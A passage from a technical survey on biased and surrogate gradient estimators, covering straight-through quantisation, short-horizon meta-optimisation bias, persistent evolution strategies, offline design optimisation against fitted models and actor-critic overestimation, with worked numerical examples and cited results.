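*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The ideal gradient for training on people's preferences would account for every line of reasoning that could lead to an answer. In practice, developers sample one, which makes the gradient noisy. Zhu and colleagues mix this gradient with one computed with the reasoning switched off, which is less noisy but more biased. If the first gradient had variance $v$ and no bias, and the second had bias $b$ and no variance, the best weight on the first would be $b^2/(b^2+v)$.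 Their general formula allows for bias and noise in both. The method beat the best alternative by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality. It also trains on an additional set of responses, so the gain may not come from lower variance alone.

The best mixture for one step may not be the best for a whole run, because its bias can leave an error that more steps don't remove. With the equal mixture of A and B, for example, the optimiser stalls where the true slope is still 0.5.

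The exchange also works in the other direction. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies objectives that combine several rewards through a curved function, for example to balance them fairly. Using estimated rewards in such a function biases the gradient, as in the first section's example with $\xi$. With a batch of $B$ trajectories, this bias can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt B$, so earlier methods needed a large batch at every step.

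Ganesh and Aggarwal use multi-level Monte Carlo instead. The method starts with an estimate from one trajectory, then draws a random level $Q$, which equals $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$. It simulates $2^Q$ trajectories, takes the difference between the estimate from all of them and the estimate from the first half, and adds this difference multiplied by $2^Q$. The multiplier exactly offsets the rarity of each level, so on average the result equals the estimate from the largest batch allowed. If that batch is 1,024, the result has the bias of 1,024 trajectories but needs only about ten on average. The total number of samples needed to come within 0.01 of the best result falls from the order of $10^8$ to $10^4$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The variance increases, because about once in a thousand steps the method multiplies a difference by 1,024. But such differences are usually small,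 so the variance grows only about as fast as the number of levels.

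## Gradients through replaced or shortened computations

Engineers sometimes alter a computation so that they can differentiate it. They may replace a step that has no useful slope, or differentiate only a short stretch of a long process. Either change can mislead the optimiser even when the gradient has no noise.

### The straight-through estimator

Quantisation means storing each of a neural network's weights in a few bits instead of 32, so that the network needs less memory and power. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Rounding to fewer than 4 bits reduces it more, so engineers include the rounding in training. The optimiser adjusts a full-precision latent weight $w$, while the network computes with the rounded value.

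Rounding, like a neuron's spiking, has no useful slope. The straight-through estimator rounds on the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function, with a slope of 1, on the backward pass. Most versions set the slope to zero outside the range the bits can represent.

Suppose the loss is $(\text{round}(w)-0.4)^2$. Any $w$ that rounds to 0 gives a loss of 0.16, and any $w$ that rounds to 1 gives 0.36, so 0 is the right choice. The straight-through gradient is $2(\text{round}(w)-0.4)$, which is −0.8 just below the threshold at 0.5 and 1.2 just above it. With a step size of 0.01, $w$ rises by 0.008 a step until it crosses 0.5, then falls by 0.012 and crosses back. The rises and falls balance only if $w$ spends 60% of its steps below the threshold and 40% above. The rounded value therefore averages 0.4, which looks right, but the average loss is

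$$0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24.$$

Staying at 0 would give 0.16. A smaller step size keeps $w$ closer to 0.5, but a run that stops at an arbitrary step still has a 40% chance of ending on the worse value.

Integrating this update gives the function the optimiser descends. It is V-shaped, with its minimum at 0.5, where the true loss jumps. Its slope is −0.8 to the left of the minimum and 1.2 to the right.

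Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, prove a result that helps to explain the error. If $u$ is uniform noise between −½ and ½, then $\text{round}(w+u)$ averages exactly $w$, so the slope of 1 is the true slope of noisy rounding, on average. This resembles Gygax and Zenke's result for a single spiking neuron. But the loss depends on more than the average. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the noisy rounded value is 1 with probability $w$, and the expected loss is

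$$(w-0.4)^2+w(1-w)=0.16+0.2\,w.$$

Its slope is 0.2, so gradient descent on it would correctly bring $w$ down to 0. With the same noise, the straight-through gradient averages $2(w-0.4)$, which is the slope of the first term and leaves out $w(1-w)$, the variance of the rounded value. The first section's example with $\xi$ had the opposite error, a variance penalty that the objective didn't include.

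The estimator can also push a weight in a direction that never lowers the loss. In an example from Yang and Aamodt, the loss is $\psi^3-\psi/4$, where $\psi$ is the rounded weight. The loss is −0.75, 0 and 0.75 at −1, 0 and 1, so lowering the weight never increases it. But the unrounded curve dips between 0 and 1, and its slope at 0 is −0.25. The straight-through update therefore raises any weight that rounds to 0 until it reaches 0.5 and starts to oscillate. Using the slope of a smooth rounding curve doesn't change the direction of the update, because it only multiplies the gradient by a positive number.

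### Oscillating weights in real networks

*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) reports the same behaviour in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, trained with 3-bit weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the end of training, about 5% of the weights were still switching between two values, and many latent weights lay right at a threshold.

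Most of the lost accuracy came from inaccurate statistics in the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each layer's outputs. During training, these layers keep running averages of the outputs' mean and variance, which the finished network then uses. When a weight jumps between two values, the outputs shift and no longer match these statistics. The mismatch was worst in layers that compute each output from only a few weights, where a single jump matters more. Measuring the statistics again after training raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5%. It made almost no difference in ResNet-18, whose layers use many more weights for each output.

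The final roundings were also poor. Nagel and colleagues redrew each oscillating weight at random from its two values, in proportion to the time it had spent at each. The redrawn networks had an average training loss of 1.355, against 1.357 for the original, so the final roundings were no better than random draws. A direct search over the roundings lowered the loss to 1.307.

One remedy tracks how often each weight reverses direction and freezes any weight that reverses too often at the value it takes more often. In the one-weight example this gives 0, the correct choice. Another remedy adds a penalty $\lambda\,(w-\text{round}(w))^2$, which pulls latent weights away from the thresholds. In the example, any $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 1.2 makes the weight settle at a value that rounds to 0. A weaker penalty doesn't stop the oscillation, and with a stronger one, a weight that starts near 1 stays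 there.

The experiments showed a similar trade-off. A strong penalty throughout training stopped nearly all the oscillation but reduced accuracy to 68.6%, apparently because it also kept weights from making useful moves. Increasing the penalty gradually gave 70.4%, and freezing gave 70.3% with almost no extra computation. Correcting the statistics gave 69.5%, less than one percentage point below either result. Oscillation may also have benefits, as the title of *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) suggests.

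### Choosing the replacement slope

Engineers also quantise activations, the outputs of a network's units. A common unit, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Its quantised version is a staircase that is flat at zero for negative inputs, rises in steps, and stays flat after the top step. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, compared three slopes for the backward pass by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

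| Backward rule | Inputs given a slope of 1 | Accuracy, 4-bit activations | Accuracy, 2-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | all | 54% | 47% |
| ReLU | positive | 87% | 48% |
| Clipped ReLU | positive, up to the top step | 91% | 88% |

Beyond either end of the staircase, a small change in the input can't alter the output. The clipped rule correctly gives a slope of 0 there, whereas a slope of 1 would mislead the optimiser.

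Yin and colleagues also analysed a two-layer network whose units output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise, with normally distributed data. With the ReLU and clipped rules, the average update is a descent direction. If the steps are small enough and the first layer's weights don't shrink to zero, the loss falls at every step, and the method converges to a minimum or a saddle point.

The identity rule appears to pass the same test, since for the first layer's weights the inner product of its average update with the true gradient is never negative. This inner product is twice that of the ReLU rule. But near some local minima it shrinks to zero while the update does not. The curvature term in the first section's descent inequality then outweighs the gain, and the loss rises. Convergence therefore requires the update to shrink as the true gradient does, in addition to a positive inner product.

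In that model, these minima are poor solutions where the first layer's weights point in exactly the wrong direction, so moving away from them might even help. The identity rule's update does vanish at the model's best solution, but in ResNet-20 the rule drove the optimiser away from good solutions too. Yin and colleagues started from the networks that the other two rules had found with 4-bit activations, and continued training with the identity rule at a learning rate of only $10^{-5}$. The training loss rose substantially within 20 epochs (passes through the data), and further training at normal rates ended at a much worse solution. The theorem also didn't predict how the ReLU rule would perform in deep networks, where the rule reached only 48% with 2-bit activations.

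### Checking the slope against the loss

A zeroth-order method avoids replacement slopes by using only values of the loss, like the estimator in Ajalloeian and Stich's experiment. This version compares the losses a small step $\epsilon$ either way along a random direction $u$:

$$g=\frac{f(\theta+\epsilon u)-f(\theta-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}\,u.$$

On average, this estimate approximates the gradient of a smoothed loss, even when $f$ itself is a step function. It is very noisy for a large network because it uses one number to estimate the slope for every weight.

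Yang and Aamodt reduce the noise by testing a direction that is mostly the straight-through gradient. With $\hat g$ for that gradient scaled to length 1, they replace $u$ with

$$v=\pm\sqrt\beta\,\hat g+\sqrt{1-\beta}\,u,$$

choosing the sign at random. If $f_s$ is the smoothed loss, the resulting update averages approximately

$$\beta\,\hat g\,(\hat g\cdot\nabla f_s)+(1-\beta)\,\nabla f_s.$$

Its inner product with $\nabla f_s$ is $\beta(\hat g\cdot\nabla f_s)^2+(1-\beta)\|\nabla f_s\|^2$, which is never negative. The straight-through gradient supplies a line to search along, and the measured losses determine which way to move along it. In the example with the target of 0.4, the straight-through update would raise $w$ from 0.45. With $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.29$, the size the paper recommends for the identity rule, the method compares a loss of 0.36 at $w=0.74$ with 0.16 at $w=0.16$, and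 lowers $w$ instead. It stops once $w$ is below 0.21, where both test points round to 0.

The method adds two forward passes to each step. With a simple quantiser and 2-bit weights, it raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier, from 62.7% to 70.1% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. With a better quantiser that learns the spacing of its levels, the gain nearly disappeared (72.8% against 72.9%, a difference within the variation between runs). For a language model with 200 million parameters outside its embedding layers, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 22.90 to 22.72. Because the extra passes take time, Yang and Aamodt also compared runs of equal duration on a smaller language model. They used the correction for the last 30% of training and gave the plain method more data to fill the same 3.7 hours. The corrected run had a perplexity of 37.9, and the plain run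 had 38.3.

These gains are modest. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the training loss was 0.23 without quantisation. With 2-bit weights, it was 2.02 using the straight-through estimator and 1.97 using the correction. The remaining gap may come from errors that the correction missed, or from limits on what the network can represent with 2-bit weights, which a better gradient can't remove.

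### Short horizons favour small steps

The final loss of a training run depends on settings such as the learning rate (the step size). In principle, meta-optimisation can adjust the learning rate by gradient descent, differentiating the final loss with respect to it back through every training step. This may take thousands of adjustments, each requiring a training run, and the gradients can explode over a long run. Engineers therefore truncate the calculation to a window of perhaps 100 steps, much as contrastive divergence cuts short its Markov chain.

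Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that such windows favour learning rates that are too small. They analyse a noisy quadratic, in which each step uses the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(\theta_i-c_i)^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $c_i$ is a random minimum near the true one, redrawn at every step. A high learning rate makes the parameters follow the random minima in steep directions, which keeps the loss high. But a high learning rate is also the only way to make quick progress in flat directions.

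Two parameters are enough to show the conflict. The steep direction has a curvature of 1 and a random minimum with mean 0 and variance 1. The flat direction has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise. Each direction contributes 0.5 to the initial loss, excluding a constant that no learning rate can change. The table compares a constant learning rate of 0.1 with a rate of 1 for 300 steps, followed by 20 steps at ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

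| Steps taken | Loss, rate 0.1 throughout | Loss, rate 1 and then decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

An optimiser that compares losses after 10, 100 or even 300 steps picks the small rate. By step 300, however, the high rate has almost eliminated the loss in the flat direction, while the run at 0.1 still has about half of its original loss there. The high rate's remaining loss is noise in the steep direction, which disappears quickly once the rate falls.

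On a quadratic with 1,000 parameters, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps. Choosing the best values one step at a time gave a final expected loss of 63.9, the best fixed values gave 42.2, and a schedule optimised for the final loss gave 4.25. Without noise, choosing one step at a time did as well as the schedule optimised for the final loss. It is also optimal if every direction has the same curvature and noise.

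They found the same bias in neural networks. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they optimised the initial learning rate and how quickly it decayed, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. Even with a 100-step horizon, meta-optimisation chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. After 20,000 training steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned for 20,000, although the classification errors differed less.

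Wu and colleagues deliberately used unbiased gradients of the short-horizon loss and optimised that loss thoroughly, so the failure came from the horizon and not from the gradient. In early trials, a weaker meta-optimiser sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on this, because a better meta-optimiser would then give worse training. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the short-horizon loss as the proxy.

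Removing the noise only inside the window doesn't solve the problem. When every step of a five-step window used the same mini-batch, meta-optimisation produced learning rates so high that training became unstable.

### When a longer window helps

In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) tested what happens without truncation. They shortened training to 200 steps on three small regression data sets, and to 1,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, so that they could differentiate through the whole run. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay from 60 random starting points. The table gives the average final test loss, in units that differ between data sets.

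| Data set | No tuning | Five-step window | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40 | 30 | 14 |
| Kin8nm | 56 | 52 | 32 |
| Power | 130 | 100 | 49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Removing the truncation greatly improved the regression results but made no difference on Fashion-MNIST, where even a five-step window gave most of the possible benefit. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the regression problems are closer to the simple quadratic, while on Fashion-MNIST the optimiser can get stuck in similarly good local optima however long the window is. The comparison favours the whole-run method because it restarted training after every adjustment and used 30 to 50 times as much computation. In longer regression runs of 4,000 steps, extending the window to the whole run didn't help, though that test allowed only 30 adjustments.

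Short-horizon tuning can therefore improve on a random starting point but still do much worse than a well-chosen schedule. How much worse depends on the problem.

A somewhat longer window may give a worse gradient estimate than a short one. Suppose a parameter affects the final loss through the last three steps of a process, which contribute 1, −2 and 1.5 to the gradient, counting back from the end. The full gradient is 0.5. A one-step window gives 1, which has the right sign, but a two-step window gives −1. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, likewise see no reason to expect the bias to shrink steadily as the window grows.

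In reinforcement learning, changing a setting also changes the data that later policies collect. Most algorithms omit this effect from the gradient. In one study, including it led to better solutions but increased variance, and it didn't always reduce the bias of a truncated estimate. None of the estimators compared in the study worked well enough to train complex learning rules over long horizons.

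### Persistent evolution strategies

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) presents a way to estimate gradients from short segments of an unrolled computation without truncation bias. Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by adding random noise $\epsilon$ to a parameter and checking whether the loss $L$ rises or falls. If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $\epsilon L/\sigma^2$ is the gradient of the smoothed loss, by the same identity behind the score-function estimator.

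Suppose a long run consists of segments, with fresh noise $\epsilon_k$ and a loss $L_k$ in segment $k$. The truncated version multiplies each loss by that segment's noise alone, so it ignores the effects of earlier segments on the current one. The persistent version keeps a running total of the noise:

$$\text{truncated: }\frac{\epsilon_kL_k}{\sigma^2},\qquad\text{persistent: }\frac{(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\dots+\epsilon_k)\,L_k}{\sigma^2}.$$

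The average of $\epsilon_jL_k/\sigma^2$ measures how changing the parameter in segment $j$ affects the loss in segment $k$. Adding these terms over all $j$ up to $k$ gives the full effect. The method needs to store only the current state of the run and the running total, and it can update the parameter after every segment. The proof assumes the parameter stays the same throughout the run, so updating it during the run brings back some bias unless the updates are small.

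The drawback of the persistent estimate is higher variance, because its running total of noise grows as the run continues. Suppose the noise $\epsilon_k$ in segment $k$ changes that segment's loss by $a\epsilon_k$ and doesn't affect later segments. Practitioners usually run pairs with opposite noise, which cancels the constant part of the loss. Both estimates then average $a$, but the truncated one has a variance of $2a^2$ and the persistent one has a variance of $(k+1)a^2$. By segment 200, the persistent estimate's variance is about 100 times that of the truncated one.

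If all earlier segments affect the current loss equally, the true gradient is $ka$. The persistent estimate averages $ka$, and its standard deviation is 1.4 times that mean, regardless of the run's length. The truncated estimate averages only $a$, so at segment 200 it misses 99.5% of the gradient. The persistent method is therefore most useful when early choices have lasting effects, and most wasteful when truncation does no harm.

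*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to train learned optimisers, small neural networks that compute the parameter updates for other networks. It divides each training run into segments of 50 steps. Even with an unbiased estimator, developers still have to decide how much each stage of training should count. Early steps dominate the training data because every run starts from the beginning but many stop early. Developers often draw run lengths from a log-uniform distribution. If lengths range from 100 to 10,000 steps, half of the runs end before step 1,000.

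To correct this, Huang and colleagues save the state of a run at its lowest loss and start some later runs from there. They also save the running total of the noise, which keeps the gradient estimates unbiased. But the later stages of a run gave larger and noisier gradients, and frequent restarts from them sometimes made training collapse. They therefore first train the learned optimiser to imitate a standard one, then gradually shift the objective towards the actual task. This makes the signal steadier but introduces a temporary bias.

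They trained the optimisers on 8-by-8-pixel images, using networks with a single layer of 32 units. The best one then trained language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters to a lower validation loss than AdamW and Muon, two widely used optimisers. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, Muon did better.

### Two kinds of altered gradient

The straight-through estimator gives a plausible slope where no useful one exists, while truncation gives the exact slope of a shorter problem, so researchers have to diagnose their failures differently. Wu and colleagues could compute the short problem's gradient exactly, so they could rule out gradient error and attribute the failure to the short horizon. With rounding, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so comparing an estimate with it doesn't show whether the estimate points in a useful direction.

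A smoothed loss can serve as a reference instead, but its slope depends on the amount of smoothing. In the example with the target of 0.4, uniform noise between −½ and ½ gives a slope of 0.2 for every $w$ between 0 and 1. Noise between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a slope of 1 for $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and zero elsewhere in that range. Wherever they aren't zero, both slopes move the weight towards the right answer, but by different amounts.

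The benefit of more computation also depends on the method. Extending the window to the whole run removes the truncation, even if intermediate lengths don't bring steady improvement. With the straight-through estimator, neither more data nor smaller steps stop the oscillation. Persistent evolution strategies and Yang and Aamodt's correction both measure how the loss responds to deliberate changes in the parameters, and these measurements get noisier as the number of parameters grows. Vuorio and colleagues note that the number of samples evolution strategies need grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which makes them easier to use for a small learned optimiser than for a large network's own weights.

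## Optimising against a learned model of the objective

When the true objective is a laboratory test or a robot trial, it provides no gradient, and each evaluation takes time and money. Engineers often fit a model, usually a neural network, to the values they have already measured, then run gradient ascent on the model to find a higher value. This model is another kind of surrogate. Fitting makes its values accurate near the measured points, but the optimiser uses its slopes, which can be badly wrong even where the values are nearly right.

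### Accurate values, inaccurate slopes

Let $f$ be the true objective, and suppose the fitted model is

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)+\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2).$$

Suppose a learned model differs from the true objective by $\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$. Its values are then off by at most $\varepsilon$, but its slope is off by $\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)/\varepsilon$, which can reach $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the model is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 100. Reducing $\varepsilon$ makes the values more accurate and the slopes less accurate, and testing the model's predictions on new points would show only the improvement in the values.

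Smoothness limits this effect. If the error in the model's value is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and the slope of that error changes at a rate of at most $M$, then the slope error is at most $\sqrt{2M\varepsilon}$. For $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.14. In the rippled model, $M$ is a million, so the bound for the same $\varepsilon$ is 141.

Accurate slopes guarantee accurate comparisons. If the slope error is at most 0.01 throughout an interval of length 1, the model's predicted difference between any two points in the interval is off by at most 0.01. The model may still be 1,000 too high everywhere, but a constant error doesn't change the slopes that gradient ascent uses.

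With several parameters, the data can leave some slopes undetermined. Take $f=x_1-10x_2^2$, and suppose every measured design has $x_2=0$. The model $x_1+3x_2$ fits all the data exactly, and would also fit any new data with $x_2=0$. Starting from the origin with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on the model first moves to $(0.1, 0.3)$, where the model predicts 1 and the true value is −0.8. After ten steps the model predicts 10 and the true value is −89.

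### Gradient search and random sampling at the same score

The theorems on light and heavy tails treat optimisation as selection among random points. Scott Garrabrant asked whether gradient search produces points that are worse by the true goal than such sampling. Gradient search usually reaches higher proxy scores, so a fair comparison has to hold the proxy score fixed. Garrabrant proposed collecting points by both methods, keeping those whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow band, and comparing their true values.

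The question came from a worry about AI systems that learn a model of human approval. Garrabrant suspected that a person's approval is a good guide to a plan's value when the plans are sampled, but a bad one when a local search has optimised them for approval.

Evan Hubinger ran the comparison on small neural networks, using code he wrote with Peter Schmidt-Nielsen. The true objective was a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten units. Hubinger first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could copy them easily. The proxy was a network of the same shape, fitted to the true objective's values at 50 random points. Hubinger then drew a million random points and moved each by 50 gradient steps on the proxy. Over ten repetitions, the searched points had fairly consistently lower true values than random points with the same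 proxy score.

The result reversed when Hubinger fitted the proxy to the true objective's gradients instead of its values. This fits the idea that a gradient search needs accurate slopes. But a gradient in ten dimensions has ten numbers where a value has one, so the gradient-fitted proxy also learned from ten times as much data at the same number of points. Also, in most applications nobody can measure the true gradient.

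John Maxwell replied that the answer depends on the shapes of the goal and the error. Gradient search does badly if the error has many sharp peaks with wide bases, because the search climbs them, while random points rarely land on top. If the error is unrelated to the goal and about equally large everywhere, Maxwell saw no reason to limit optimisation, since the highest proxy scores tend to occur where the goal and the error are both high. The proxy's gradient can still point partly towards the goal when the error is steep. If the error's gradient is ten times as long as the goal's and at right angles to it, the proxy's gradient lies 84 degrees from the goal's, which still meets the descent condition.

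Maxwell added that a fitted model is likely to violate the assumption of equal error, because its errors grow with distance from the training data. The points with the highest scores may then be far from the data and score highly mainly because of error.

John Wentworth objected that random functions are the wrong way to study Goodhart's law. If nobody knows anything about the error, the point with the highest proxy score is still the best guess, so Goodhart's law doesn't arise. In practice, Wentworth argued, a proxy is usually one of several factors that affect an outcome, and raising it worsens the others. In a familiar story, Soviet planners judged nail factories by how many nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Such trade-offs become unavoidable only when the easy improvements have run out, so a simulation that starts from random settings may miss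 them.

This objection weakens the experiment as a model of badly chosen targets. It matters less for fitted models, where the proxy really is a network trained on a limited sample.

### Offline design optimisation

In offline design optimisation, engineers have measured values for a fixed set of designs, such as proteins, materials or robot bodies, and must propose better designs without testing any along the way. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure of plain gradient ascent on a learned model to the shape of the data. Valid designs often form a thin sheet in a space with many dimensions, like the designs with $x_2=0$ above. If the model overestimates designs off the sheet, it leads the optimiser towards designs that score badly or aren't valid at all.

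Their remedy lowers the model's predictions in the places where the optimiser would go. Training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the data set, $y$ is a measured value, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the correction. The distribution $\mu$ consists of the points that 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model reach from designs in the data. The first term pushes predictions down at those points and up at the data, so that the model doesn't simply sink everywhere. The last term is ordinary regression.

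A linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ shows the effect on the slopes. Suppose that $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the data, and that $x_2$ is always 0. With a step size of 0.05, 50 steps move every point by $2.5w$. If $\alpha=0.1$ and each update treats the points reached as fixed, the correction pulls each slope towards zero at a rate of 0.25 times its size. The data don't constrain $w_2$, so it falls from 3 to 0. Regression pulls $w_1$ towards the true slope of 1, and the two effects balance at 0.8. The model's gradient now points along the sheet where the data lie. It is slightly too short, which only slows the search.

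Trabucco and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average prediction over the points the optimiser reaches is no higher than their average true value. The proof relies on a simplified theory of neural networks, and predictions at individual points can still be too high. A low prediction can also have the wrong slope. If $\alpha$ is too large, the optimiser never moves away from the training data.

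In the experiments, each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. The ensemble method uses the lowest prediction from several models as its objective.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | Ensemble minimum | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
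| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.06 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DNA binding | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On Ant, plain ascent made good designs worse. On the last two tasks it did slightly better than the conservative method, so following a fitted model isn't always harmful. The superconductor result is hard to interpret because the "true" score there comes from another fitted model, a random forest trained on more data.

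On Hopper, plain gradient ascent produced good controllers if stopped after the right number of steps, but further steps quickly made them worse, while the conservative model's solutions stayed good. Knowing when to stop would have required evaluating the true objective.

### Matching gradients

*Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an inaccurate gradient can worsen the result of a search. It compares two searches that start from the same design and take $m$ steps of size $\lambda$, one along the model's gradient and one along the true gradient. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two gradients at any design, $\ell$ the steepest true slope, and $\mu$ now the fastest rate at which the true gradient changes.

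If the searches are a distance $d_k$ apart after $k$ steps, the true gradients at their two positions differ by at most $\mu d_k$, and the model adds an error of at most $\delta$. So

$$d_{k+1}\le(1+\lambda\mu)\,d_k+\lambda\delta.$$

Adding this up over $m$ steps and multiplying by the steepest slope limits the difference between the final true values to

$$m\lambda\ell\,(1+\lambda\mu)^{m-1}\,\delta.$$

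With $\ell=\mu=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the limit is 2.7 times $\delta$ after 100 steps and over 200,000 times $\delta$ after 1,000. Hoang and colleagues keep the step size at or below $1/m$, so the limit stays below $\ell e^\mu\delta$. But the search along the true gradient then covers at most a distance $\ell$, so the guarantee applies only to short searches. The guarantee also depends on the worst gradient error over all possible designs, which engineers can't measure from a fixed data set.

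To reduce the gradient error without access to true gradients, the method uses pairs of measured designs. For designs $x$ and $x'$, it minimises

$$\Big(f(x')-f(x)-(x'-x)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla\hat f\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\Big)^2.$$

The integral adds up the model's slope along the straight line between the designs. The method approximates this integral from gradients at a few points on the line. It also arranges the designs into sequences with rising values and adds an ordinary regression loss.

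The gradient matching loss measures errors in predicted differences, because the integral term equals $\hat f(x')-\hat f(x)$ exactly by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A model that fits every measured value therefore has zero loss, even if its gradient is wrong in directions the data don't cover. The model $x_1+3x_2$ from the earlier example has zero loss because no pair of designs differs in $x_2$. Any advantage over ordinary regression must come from something else, such as the choice of pairs or the approximation of the integral.

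Gradient matching nonetheless performed well. Hoang and colleagues ranked ten methods on each of six tasks by each method's best of 128 designs, then divided the ranks by ten. Gradient matching had the best average, 0.28, although it came first on only one task. The next best, at 0.37, was CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients. Without the regression loss, gradient matching did worse on four of the six tasks.

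The same experiments show how much the best score among 128 designs can overstate a method's typical performance. On Hopper, the best design from plain ascent scored 0.78 and the median design scored 0.09. For the conservative model, the best scored 2.27 and the median 0.38. An engineer who could build only one design would get a much poorer result than the best scores suggest.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) questions whether a model should aim to match either values or gradients. It argues that the model mainly needs to rank near-optimal designs above worse ones, and proves advantages for ranking over regression. This is compatible with the need for good slopes, because if a smooth model ranks all designs correctly, its gradient points in the same direction as the true one wherever neither is zero, even if its values are far off. For example, $e^f$ ranks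 designs in the same order as $f$, and its gradient, $e^f\nabla f$, is a positive multiple of $\nabla f$.

But ranking doesn't solve the problem of missing data. The same paper identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error, and finds a regime where no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. Other methods rely on outside assumptions. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) trains a model by gradient matching on many synthetic functions, then fine-tunes it on the few real measurements. This can help only as far as the real objective resembles the synthetic ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), a review of the field, also describes methods that train a generative model to propose good designs directly, instead of searching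 on a fitted model.

The problem is much easier if the optimiser can still test designs. In the two-parameter example, a test after the first step would return −0.8 where the model predicts 1, and refitting would correct the slope. *Zero Grads Ever Given* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2023) applies this idea to computer graphics, where a renderer can score any setting but provides no gradient. The method repeatedly samples the objective near the current parameters, updates a small model of the smoothed objective, and takes a step along the model's gradient. The model only has to be accurate near the current parameters. The method handled problems with up to 35,000 variables. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) also queries the true function during the search, because models trained offline become unreliable outside their data.

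### Critics that overrate actions

Actor-critic reinforcement learning fits a model of the objective while the optimiser is using it. The actor is a policy that chooses an action $a$ in each state $s$, and the critic is a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts future discounted reward. In the version for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the actor's parameters follow the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, but the critic learns by temporal-difference updates, which fit the value of $Q$ rather than its slope.

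The actor's updates favour actions that the critic overrates, even if the critic has no bias. Suppose the true value rises with the action at a slope of 0.5. The critic's value is exact at the current action, but its slope is 1.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. The actor moves the action by 0.1 in whichever direction the critic's slope is positive:

| Critic's slope | Move | Predicted gain | True gain |
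|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0 |

This is the optimiser's curse with a gradient step in place of a choice between options. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves a general version by comparing the actor's step, which follows the critic's gradient, with an equally long step along the true gradient. If the steps are small enough, the actor's step raises the critic's prediction at least as much as the true-gradient step does, but raises the true value no more than that step does. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the result of the true-gradient step on average, its estimate for the actor's step must be either correct or too high.

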